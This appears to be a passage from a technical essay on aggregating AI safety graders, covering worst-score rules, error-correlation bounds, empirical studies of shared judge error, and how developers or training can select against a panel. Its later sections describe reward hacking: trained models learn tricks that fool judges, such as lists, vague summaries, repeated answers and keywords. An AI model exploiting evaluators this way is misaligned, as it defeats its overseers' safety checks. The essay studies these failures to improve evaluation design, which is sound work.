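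Chen also warns against fitting the Gaussian model with the correlation between yes-or-no misses. The model's $\rho$ is the correlation between the underlying numerical errors, which is higher. Pinasco and colleagues quote a formula by Sheppard for the chance that two such errors have the same given sign, $1/4 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. At $\rho = 0.5$ this chance is one third, and the correlation between the two graders' misses is also one third. A certifier who entered one third as $\rho$ would calculate that nine unbiased graders all underrate the risk about 5% of the time, when the correct figure is 10%. Converting the yes-or-no correlation to the underlying one, called the tetrachoric correlation, avoids this error.

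### A bound that needs no assumption about dependence

A certifier can avoid choosing between these models by asking how bad the result could be under any pattern of shared error. Suppose that grader $i$ underrates the risk with probability $p_i$. Then, however the graders' errors are related,

$$P(A_k < t) \le \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n-k+1}.$$

The proof uses the guarantee that if at least $k$ graders don't underrate the risk, the k-worst average doesn't either. The rule can therefore overstate safety only when at least $n-k+1$ graders underrate the risk at once. Let $N$ be the number who do, and let $P$ be the probability that $N$ is at least $n-k+1$. The expected value of $N$ is the sum of the $p_i$, even if the graders' errors are correlated. It is also at least $P(n-k+1)$, because $N$ is never negative. Dividing by $n-k+1$ gives the bound $P \le \sum_i p_i/(n-k+1)$.

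For the maximum rule there is a simpler bound that is at least as good. All the graders can't underrate the risk more often than the most reliable one does, so

$$P(A_1 < t) \le \min_i p_i.$$

Here are the results for nine graders who each underrate the risk 10% of the time. The last column is the chance, if their errors were independent, that enough of them would underrate the risk to break the guarantee.

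| k | Graders who must underrate the risk together | Bound for any dependence | Same event with independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.0000001% |
| 2 | 8 | 11.3% | 0.000008% |
| 3 | 7 | 12.9% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 5 | 18% | 0.09% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 61% |

The difference between the last two columns shows how much of the panel's apparent safety depends on assumptions about how the graders' errors are related, which is nearly all of it. For $k = 1$ the bound is 10%, the same as for one grader alone, and for $k = 3$ it is slightly worse.

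Statisticians have long used this kind of counting. *E-values* (2019) describes Rüger's 1978 rule for combining p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if a hypothesis were true. The rule takes the $k$-th smallest of $K$ p-values and multiplies it by $K/k$. The result is valid however the tests depend on each other. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) has a version for ranges that should each contain an unknown value. If each of $K$ ranges misses the value with probability $\alpha$, a majority vote among them misses it with probability at most $\alpha K/\lceil K/2 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For nine ranges that each miss with probability 10%, this bound is 18%, the same as the bound for $k = 5$.

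At the other extreme, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) considers keeping only the values that lie in every range. That works only if no range is wrong, so the guaranteed success rate is $1 - K\alpha$, or 10% for nine ranges. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The 90% there poorly describes how the mean normally behaves, since one low score often does little harm. But no better guarantee is possible without knowing how low that score might be.

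For graders with equal error rates, the bound is also the best possible without more information. Take $k = 3$. Suppose that on 12.9% of models, seven graders chosen at random for each model underrate the risk, while the other two are exactly right. On all other models, no grader underrates it. Each grader then underrates the risk on seven ninths of 12.9% of models, which is 10%. Whenever the seven are wrong, the top three scores are two correct ones and one that is too low, so their average is too low. The same construction gives the worst case for majority voting.

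When some graders are more reliable than others, the certifier can get a tighter bound on the chance of failure than the average error rate gives. If the $k$ most reliable graders all avoid underrating the risk, the guarantee holds whatever the rest do, so the chance of failure is at most the sum of the $k$ smallest $p_i$. Suppose three graders each underrate the risk 2% of the time and the other six each do so 10% of the time. For $k = 3$, the general formula gives a bound of $0.66/7$, or 9.4%, while adding up the three smallest error rates gives 6%. For the maximum rule, the bound is 2%. Adding one very reliable grader can therefore improve the guarantee more than adding many ordinary ones, although independence would suggest the opposite.

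A certifier can also lower every $p_i$ by adding a fixed allowance to the scores. An unbiased grader with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 points underrates the risk half the time. Adding 12.8 points to its scores reduces this to 10%, and the maximum rule over nine such graders then overstates safety at most 10% of the time, however their errors depend on one another. But noise already raises the highest score, and the allowance adds to that excess. If the nine graders are independent, the highest score will be about 28 points too high on average, and a model with a true risk of 30 will usually fail a limit of 40. One grader with the same allowance would have the same 10% guarantee and an average excess of only 12.8 points.

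The bound depends on the $p_i$ being accurate for the models under assessment. A grader who underrates the risk of 10% of models in a general test set may do so for a much larger share of dangerous models, or of models that developers have tuned to score well with that grader. Estimating the $p_i$ also requires cases whose true risk is known, so even the method that assumes nothing about dependence needs evidence from outside the panel.

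## How much error real panels share

AI judges on real panels share much of their error. Most measurements come from tasks with an answer key, such as language inference, mathematics and code. The few studies of safety ratings are small, and their findings conflict on whether AI judges are too lenient or too harsh.

### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. This task, natural language inference, is not a safety task. 100 people had labelled each pair, so Kohli could treat the most common human label as the right answer. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

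Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every question and correlated these records for each pair of judges. The mean correlation was 0.391. Question difficulty explains little of this, because the mean fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the judges.

The effective number of graders converts this correlation into a panel size. If the errors of $n$ graders have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a mean correlation $\bar\rho$, their average has an error variance of $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)\bar\rho]/n$. The average of $m$ independent graders has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The effective number is the $m$ that makes the two equal:

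$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

Averaging these nine judges therefore reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones would. The 95% interval for the effective number of judges is 2.07 to 2.31, but it accounts only for the choice of questions, and a different set of judges might give a different figure. Panels of five already had an effective number of 1.96. As the number of judges $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\bar\rho$, which is about 2.6 here, so more judges of the same kind would add very little.

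The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Stable methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of these they chose the same wrong label, so those errors could not be detected from their votes. Just over half of the joint mistakes came from seeing a contradiction where there was none. In a safety panel, such a tendency would be a shared bias.

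The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of inference questions, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. People seem to share less error, since Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the original questions were worth 5.8 independent ones. But human labels also defined the right answer, so the comparison probably overstates their advantage.

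#### Why the effective number does not fit worst-score rules

The effective number describes averages because its derivation compares the variances of two averages. The maximum rule understates the risk only when every grader does, which can happen more or less often than the effective number suggests.

The effective number of graders can understate the benefit of a larger panel. Increasing a Gaussian panel from nine graders to 99 at a correlation of 0.5 raises the effective number only from 1.8 to 1.98, but it cuts the maximum rule's failure rate from 10% to 1%. A common cause of error makes the effective number overstate the panel's protection instead. Ghanem and Al-Bander's nine auditors had an effective number of two, but all nine missed the same 4.64% of faults, compared with 1% for two independent auditors.

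Kohli's correlation can still give a rough idea of how often a whole safety panel might underrate a risk. Suppose nine safety graders' yes-or-no errors had this correlation, the Gaussian model held, and each grader was equally likely to overrate or underrate the risk. Sheppard's formula would then give a correlation of about 0.58 between their underlying numerical errors. All nine would underrate the risk about 13% of the time, compared with 0.2% if their errors were independent.

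### How often every model fails

For a worst-score rule, a direct count of joint failures is more useful than a correlation. Chen counted joint failures among 67 models on mathematics questions, 18 on programming and 52 on multiple-choice science.

| Task | Questions every model got wrong | All-miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
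| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |

On MATH-500, a Gaussian model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of questions, less than half the observed rate, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. With only 17 joint failures, a few marking mistakes would change the comparison. Chen's software marked the answers automatically, and a question that some models answered correctly would still count as a joint failure if the software recognised none of their correct answers.

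On the science questions, at least one model always answered correctly when they could choose from a list, but all of them failed on about one question in eight when Chen removed the options. The format matters because, with dozens of models and a short list, one of them will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck.

A safety judge that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" is in a similar position. In a large panel, random errors alone will lead some judge to flag a dangerous model, but they will also lead judges to flag safe models, so these chance alarms don't help a certifier. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour has no list of answers to choose from, so the rate for written answers is probably the better guide for that work.

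Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages don't apply to yes-or-no safety verdicts, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

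The team's test of AI judges is more relevant. It used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the other models. This judge gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had erred. A safety judge may similarly be most likely to pass a harmful response that it would have given itself.

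AI agents also fail together when they carry out tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two agents running the same small Mistral model worked on 6,000 missions, and software checked whether either had broken a hard rule. One failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

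In that experiment the first agent handed its work to the second, so one failure could have caused the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried two arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output, and the agents' failures were still strongly associated. The handover may have increased the overlap, but it can't explain all of it.

#### What carries over to safety ratings

Models failed together far more often than independence predicts on every kind of open-ended task, and the same pattern probably holds for safety panels. The specific rates don't carry over, because an all-miss rate depends on how hard the cases are, and Chen's rates alone range from zero to 12.7%. The direction of an error also matters in safety grading, unlike in mathematics, because a grader that errs on the harsh side hasn't missed a danger.

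Safety ratings also have no answer key, so some apparent error is a difference in standards between the judges and the people who check them. The same problem affects other grading by rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists unwritten conventions that the human raters followed as one possible cause.

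### Four AI judges and two clinicians

The most useful evidence on safety ratings comes from a medical study that compared several ways of combining the same judges' ratings. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), a physician took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and gave the rest to four AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. An appropriate reply would point out that information was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the AI judges had decided.

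The four AI judges called 66% to 84% of those 50 replies appropriate. The stricter clinician accepted 52%, and all four judges were significantly more lenient than that clinician. The other clinician accepted 70%, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient.

The table shows what would have happened under different voting rules. Under the maximum rule, one objection is enough to reject a reply. If rejection takes two objections, a reply needs three approvals, a strict majority, to pass. If it takes three, a reply can pass on a tie.

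| Rule | Inappropriate replies passed (stricter clinician) | Appropriate replies rejected (stricter clinician) | Inappropriate replies passed (other clinician) | Appropriate replies rejected (other clinician) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection rejects | 8 of 24 | 3 of 26 | 5 of 15 | 9 of 35 |
| Two objections reject | 12 of 24 | 3 of 26 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 35 |
| Three objections reject | 16 of 24 | 1 of 26 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 35 |
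| Grok 4.3 alone | 9 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 5 of 15 | 7 of 35 |

The maximum rule did best of the three voting rules by the stricter clinician's standard. It passed half as many inappropriate replies as the tie rule and wrongly rejected only two more replies. Its chance-corrected agreement with that clinician was 0.56, compared with 0.39 for a strict majority and 0.30 for the tie rule. But the 95% intervals for the maximum rule (0.27 to 0.79) and the tie rule (0.08 to 0.48) overlap. The three rules performed similarly by the other clinician's standard, with agreement of 0.38 for the maximum rule, 0.33 for a strict majority and 0.35 for the tie rule.

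Requiring one objection and requiring two give different results on only four replies, those to which exactly one judge objected. The stricter clinician agreed with that judge on all four, and the other clinician agreed on two. Four replies are too few to settle which rule is better. Afrasyab calls the comparison exploratory because it tested eight rules on 50 replies, drawn from only 33 prompts, without correcting for the number of rules tested.

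#### What got past all four judges

The maximum rule still passed eight of the 24 replies (a third) that the stricter clinician called inappropriate. With so few replies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 55%, and the repeated prompts widen that range. If the four judges had erred independently at their individual miss rates, all four would have missed only about two of the 24.

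Grok 4.3 provided most of the panel's protection. Alone, it passed nine of the 24, and the other three judges together caught just one more. By the other clinician's standard, those three caught nothing that Grok had missed and wrongly rejected two more replies. However, the certifier would have needed the clinicians' ratings to know which judge to keep.

Agreement among the judges was no guide to their accuracy, since they agreed more often where they were further from the human raters. Afrasyab checked which of the shortened messages lacked information that a clinician would need. The judges were unanimous on 88% of the replies to those messages, and their approval rate was 27 percentage points above the human majority's. Where the question was still answerable, they were unanimous on 65% of the replies, and the gap was 14 points.

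Some of the gap may reflect the design. The deletion often cut messages off mid-word, and seven of the 33 prompts were administrative or rewriting tasks. Afrasyab, whose company paid for the study, was one of the three human raters, although the leniency relative to the stricter clinician doesn't depend on those ratings. The two clinicians may also have held different but reasonable views, with one wanting the model to ask before advising and the other accepting conditional advice.

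### Safety panels with other kinds of error

*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) had three AI judges from three providers score 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more lenient than the other two. It scored 9.7% of the messages that dealt with a crisis as failures, compared with 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

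In one conversation, the user was holding blades, and the chatbot responded warmly but did not offer resources or involve the parent who was present. Gemini gave the response full marks for handling the crisis. The three judges' average score was above 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, where anything below 2.5 counted as a failure. A worst-score rule suits this problem well.

On empathy, however, the judges sometimes gave high scores to warmth without substance, which the instructions told them to mark down. In the cases where the judges and a psychologist differed most, the judges gave such messages 4 or 5, while the psychologist gave them 1 or 2. No choice of k would correct that. The three judges also agreed less on empathy than on any other quality, so even wide disagreement doesn't guarantee that one of them is right.

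The study also recorded whether each judge noticed a crisis, which gives a rough measure of the maximum rule's misses and false alarms. The psychologist flagged about 12 of 173 messages. Each judge missed two or three of those, so the maximum rule, which accepts a flag from any judge, would have missed two at most. But Claude alone raised 15 flags that the psychologist did not, and the rule would have kept all of them. These figures rest on one psychologist, who works for the Keemans' lab and helped design the scoring.

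Majority voting did no better than the best single judge in a study of responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges answer seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses. After correcting for chance, the best judge's agreement with a human consensus was 0.75, and the majority's was 0.74. A majority can outvote a judge who is right, so this result is only weak evidence of how a stricter rule would have done.

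AI judges can also be much too harsh. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), by the same physician as the four-judge study, examined a very similar fault, confident medical answers based on too little information. Its main judge, the small model GPT-5.4-nano, called 44% of 120 answers unsafe, whereas the majority of three clinicians called 6.7% unsafe.

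A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated 3,534 of the answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated. GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 of them unsafe that Claude rated safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. Two clinicians reviewed 46 of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and agreed with Claude on all of them. For a panel of these two judges, the maximum rule would have given almost the same results as GPT-5.4-nano alone. On the 120 answers that the clinicians rated, about 85% of GPT-5.4-nano's alarms were false.

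Other comparisons with people are just as mixed. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of AI judges scored health agents' clinical safety 0.95 points lower on average than licensed clinicians did. But in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three AI judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, by as much as twenty to one for the judge Fanar. Another judge made more false alarms than misses.

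A certifier therefore can't apply a single allowance for AI leniency. The direction of the error depends on the judge, the definition of harm and perhaps the human raters used for comparison. In the *UDHRBench* study, one judge's safety filter also disproportionately often blocked it from rating responses that violated the standard. A certifier who dropped the missing scores would lose that judge's evidence about the worst cases.

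### Whether judges from different providers help

Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared error only slightly in the available measurements. The next table compares the mean error correlation for models from the same family and models from different families. None of the tasks tested involved safety.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference | 0.436 | 0.389 |
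| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, harder multiple-choice questions | 0.402 | 0.380 |

At Kohli's correlations, nine judges from one family would have an effective number of 2.0, and nine from nine different families would have 2.2. The panel had only two same-family pairs, so the first figure is uncertain. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. Some of that fall is due to the smaller panel, but the mean correlation also rose to about 0.44.

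Using a different model reduces shared failures more than using a different company does. Bhardwaj and colleagues started with two identical agents and replaced one, first with another model from the same company and then with a model from another company. They measured how strongly the two agents' failures were linked using an odds ratio, which is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. Independent agents would have an odds ratio of 1. In the main experiment, the ratio was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 for two models from one company and 107 for models from two companies. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, and changing the company brought no consistent gain across all three arrangements.

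In one arrangement of the experiment, two of the three agents always ran the same model, whichever model the third ran. The link between those two did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so the drop elsewhere probably came from changing the model rather than from another difference between the runs.

On at least one leaderboard, accuracy predicts shared mistakes better than having the same developer does. In the 71-model comparison by Kim and colleagues, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, but the rate rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the 349-model leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5.0 points, while sharing a developer added 6.6 and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6. The judges with the lowest individual error rates may therefore be the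 most likely to err together, which makes it harder to choose a panel.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify similar models from their writing. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, since texts that share structure compress well together. They then removed the part of the result that response length and how often each character appeared would explain.

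Pairs of models whose writing differed more on the compression measure gave fewer matching wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The link was modest, with a mean correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning predicted no reduction after controlling for the compression measure. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than groups of similar accuracy. A certifier could use this method to shortlist judges without labelled safety data, but would still have to test whether those judges miss different dangers.

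A separate reason to check who made each judge is that a judge may favour its own developer's models. In the four-judge medical study, GPT-5.5 called 86% of its own replies appropriate, while the other three judges approved 70% on average. About 11 points of that gap remained after Afrasyab allowed for GPT-5.5's general leniency. With 50 replies, the result for GPT-5.5 alone could be chance, but the tendency was statistically significant across all four models. In the mental-health study, Keeman and Keeman found that Gemini scored messages from its own family almost a point higher than the other judges did, while the GPT and Claude judges were slightly harsh on their own families' messages.

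Favouritism does less damage under a k-sum than under an average. If k stays the same, adding a judge can't lower the average of the k highest (worst) scores, because a new score enters that average only by replacing a lower one. A biased judge does harm when it replaces a stricter one. It can also do harm under CVaR with a fixed tail fraction, because each extra judge increases the number of scores in the tail. With a tail of one third, adding three lenient judges to a panel of nine means averaging four scores instead of three, which would lower the result in the nine-grader example from 48.3 to 41.3.

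## What happens when a model or its developer selects against the panel

The calculations so far treat the graders' errors as random. But a developer may train dozens of versions of a model and submit the one with the best scores, or choose which graders to hire. Both practices favour errors that make a model look safer, so a rule that rarely understates the risk of any given model can often understate the risk of the one submitted.

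### Submitting the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has several versions of a model, each with a true risk of 50, above the limit of 40. Each of nine graders is right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, and any two graders' errors on the same version have a correlation of 0.5. Errors on different versions are independent. The table gives the chance that at least one version passes.

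| Versions tried | Mean | k = 3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 61% | 12% | 6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 44% |

The maximum rule does best because the highest of the nine scores is, on average, 10.5 points above the panel's mean. That margin stays the same as the developer tries more versions, but the largest error in the lenient direction keeps growing. Real versions of one model share many flaws, so 100 of them would probably amount to far fewer independent tries.

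Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how fast this error can grow. They wrote it for picking the best of several answers by average quality score, so the signs are reversed here for risk scores. Let $b$ be the panel's average understatement across versions, and let $y_j$ be the amount by which the mean score understates the risk of version $j$ beyond $b$. Whichever of the $K$ versions the developer submits, the understatement is at most $b$ plus the largest $y_j$, and

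$$E\left[\max_j y_j\right] \le \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

Here $v$ measures how widely the $y_j$ vary, and for normally distributed errors it is their variance. The proof assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that the average of $e^{\lambda y_j}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. In effect, very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. For positive $\lambda$, $e^{\lambda \max_j y_j}$ can't exceed the sum of all $K$ terms $e^{\lambda y_j}$, which averages at most $K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

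$$E\left[\max_j y_j\right] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

For the nine graders in the table, $v$ is 55.6. The bound is 16 points for ten versions, 23 for 100 and 28 for 1,000, while the actual averages are 11, 19 and 24. This slow growth is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the tails of the graders' errors. If the graders are usually accurate and occasionally very wrong, $v$ can be much larger than the variance. In this example, a 100-point scale allows $v$ to be as large as 2,500. The bound for ten versions would then be 107 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the length of the scale.

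#### Why the proof covers averages and not the k-sum

The theorem applies to any weighted average whose weights are the same for every version. The combined error is then a weighted sum of the graders' errors with fixed weights, so $v$ follows from how those errors vary together. In a k-worst average, the weights depend on which graders are harshest on each version, so the proof doesn't apply.

Half of the result still holds. The k-worst average is at least as high as the mean for every version, so it can't understate any version's risk by more than the mean does. The same bound therefore applies to the largest understatement among the $K$ versions.

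The other half of the theorem bounds how much more dangerous the chosen version is than the safest one available. For the mean, the expected difference is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. This bound doesn't carry over to a worst-score rule, which may greatly overestimate the safest version's risk and so steer the developer away from it. Afrin and Shihab have a second theorem that covers any rule fixed in advance, including a k-sum, but it relies on outside measurements of true risk.

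The bound for averages also holds when the developer designs each version after seeing earlier versions' scores, provided the errors on the next version still meet the same tail condition given everything the developer has seen. Whether they meet it is doubtful once the developer has learned what the graders miss.

#### A test with real judges

Afrin and Shihab tested six ways of combining five AI judges' scores to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The judges scored quality, so the lowest score was the harshest. Picking the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the mean, a difference well within the margin of error. Of the five alternatives to the mean, all but an average weighted by the judges' error covariances inflated the chosen answers' scores more than the mean did. The test could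 have missed a modest advantage because the model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it chooses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Much of a correlation like this can come from differences between prompts, which don't help the judge choose among answers to one prompt. Similarly, a grader that separates dangerous models from safe ones may be much worse at comparing ten versions of the same model.

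### Training against the panel

Researchers tried worst-score rules on reward models before anyone proposed them for safety panels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used an ensemble of five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model served as the ground truth, labelling the training data and judging the results. In some runs, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. They compared the mean of the five rewards with the lowest reward, and with the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

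In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and a rule chose one. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean score eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but the lowest-score and variance rules did not. When the language model was instead trained on the scores, both of these rules reduced the decline, but they prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

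This is the best evidence that a worst-score rule can withstand selection, but the test was favourable because the wrong labels were random, whereas human labellers can all make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences for two of its three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately and did not differ only in the final stage of training. On one summarisation task, summaries produced using a single reward model beat the untuned model's 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The choice of rule for combining scores mattered little. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the paper found that taking the lowest score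 was worse overall, although cautious rules were slightly ahead for smaller reward models on that task.

The team also found five tricks that language models learned when trained on an ensemble's mean score. About half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Models trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is harder to contradict.

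The team also trained against each of the five reward models separately, and the results suggest how a worst-score rule would have done. Lists became that common with only three of the reward models, so the other two might have kept lists rarer under such a rule. But all five rewarded short summaries without numbers, and no rule for combining their scores could have corrected that. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a model's answers far from the reward models' data, where all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

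*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows mathematically why averaging can't fix this. As an ensemble of $n$ similar reward models grows, training on their mean reward approaches training on the reward such models would give on average, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that average reward is wrong, a larger ensemble only brings the model closer to the wrong target.

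Their analysis also shows why training can do more damage than choosing among a few versions. The best possible training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the ensemble overrates one of two equally good answers by one point and scores the other correctly, training multiplies the probability of the overrated answer relative to the other by $e^{1/\tau}$. This factor is 7.4 when $\tau$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1.

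#### When every judge accepts the same trick

The same problem has appeared in newer experiments with AI judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics using judges that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. When the model was its own only judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer many times or to insist that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

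Adding three judges from other model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The reward averaged the logarithms of the four judges' probabilities, which gives a sceptical judge much more influence than an ordinary average does. If three judges give 90% and the fourth gives 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives a combined probability of 29%. Even so, the model found patterns that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judges the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

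An optimiser can find such weaknesses without any hint of where to look. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the optimiser found the judge's sensitivity to certain keywords. Nothing in the record of earlier changes pointed to that weakness, and no one could have told from the scores alone whether the agent had really improved.

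Worst-case training can come with a guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that errors aren't shared. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split a set of human preferences into separate parts and train one model on each. For each answer, they use the lowest adjusted probability that any of the models gives it. They prove that this avoids over-optimisation when there are finitely many prompts and answers, and it outperformed the standard method for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Training on separate data makes the models' random errors more independent. However, the proof assumes that every preference label comes from the true reward with random noise, so it doesn't cover a mistake that most labellers make.

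### Choosing the graders

A developer who can't change the model's scores may still be able to change the panel. The possible manipulations depend on whether the certifier fixes $k$ or a tail fraction. The table shows how changing the panel affects the result in the nine-grader example, which has scores of 62, 48, 35, 20, 18, 15, 12, 10 and 5 and a limit of 40.

| Change to the panel | k = 3 | Worst third |
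|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Remove the grader that gave 62 | 34.3 | 36.1 |
| Add four graders that give 5 | 48.3 | 39.5 |
| Add nine graders that give 5 | 48.3 | 33.0 |
| Count the grader that gave 62 twice | 57.3 | 55.1 |

With $k$ fixed, adding graders never lowers the result, but removing one strict grader is enough to pass this model. With a fixed fraction, either removing that grader or adding four lenient ones is enough. Counting a strict grader twice raises the result under both rules, which a competitor might exploit if it could influence the panel. Splitting the grader's weight between its copies prevents this under CVaR but not under a k-sum, so the certifier has to decide beforehand what counts as a separate grader.

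A developer that tests privately can remove several graders instead of just one. Suppose it consults 18 graders and discloses only the nine most lenient. The maximum rule then returns the ninth-lowest of the 18 scores, which is just below the median of all the graders consulted. With $k = 3$, the result is lower still. The certificate would describe a worst-score rule but omit the harsher half of the scores.

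The k-worst average can't understate the risk if at least $k$ graders on the panel don't understate it. If a developer may be able to remove $m$ graders, this guarantee requires that at least $k + m$ of the original graders don't understate the risk. With $k = 3$ and two possible removals, that is at least five of the nine graders.

### The precedent of credit ratings

Banking regulators have faced a similar problem for years. Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and regulators convert each rating into a risk weight, which determines how much capital a bank must hold against the loan. When two ratings disagree, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international standards for banks, requires the bank to use the higher risk weight. With three or more ratings, the bank takes the two lowest risk weights and uses the higher of them.

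The rule uses the second-lowest risk weight, which is the maximum when a bond has two ratings and the median when it has three. It becomes more lenient as the number of ratings grows. Applied to the nine graders' risk scores, it would give 10. Once a bond has two ratings, another one can lower its risk weight but never raise it. Adding a grader has the opposite effect on a k-worst average with fixed $k$, which can rise but never fall.

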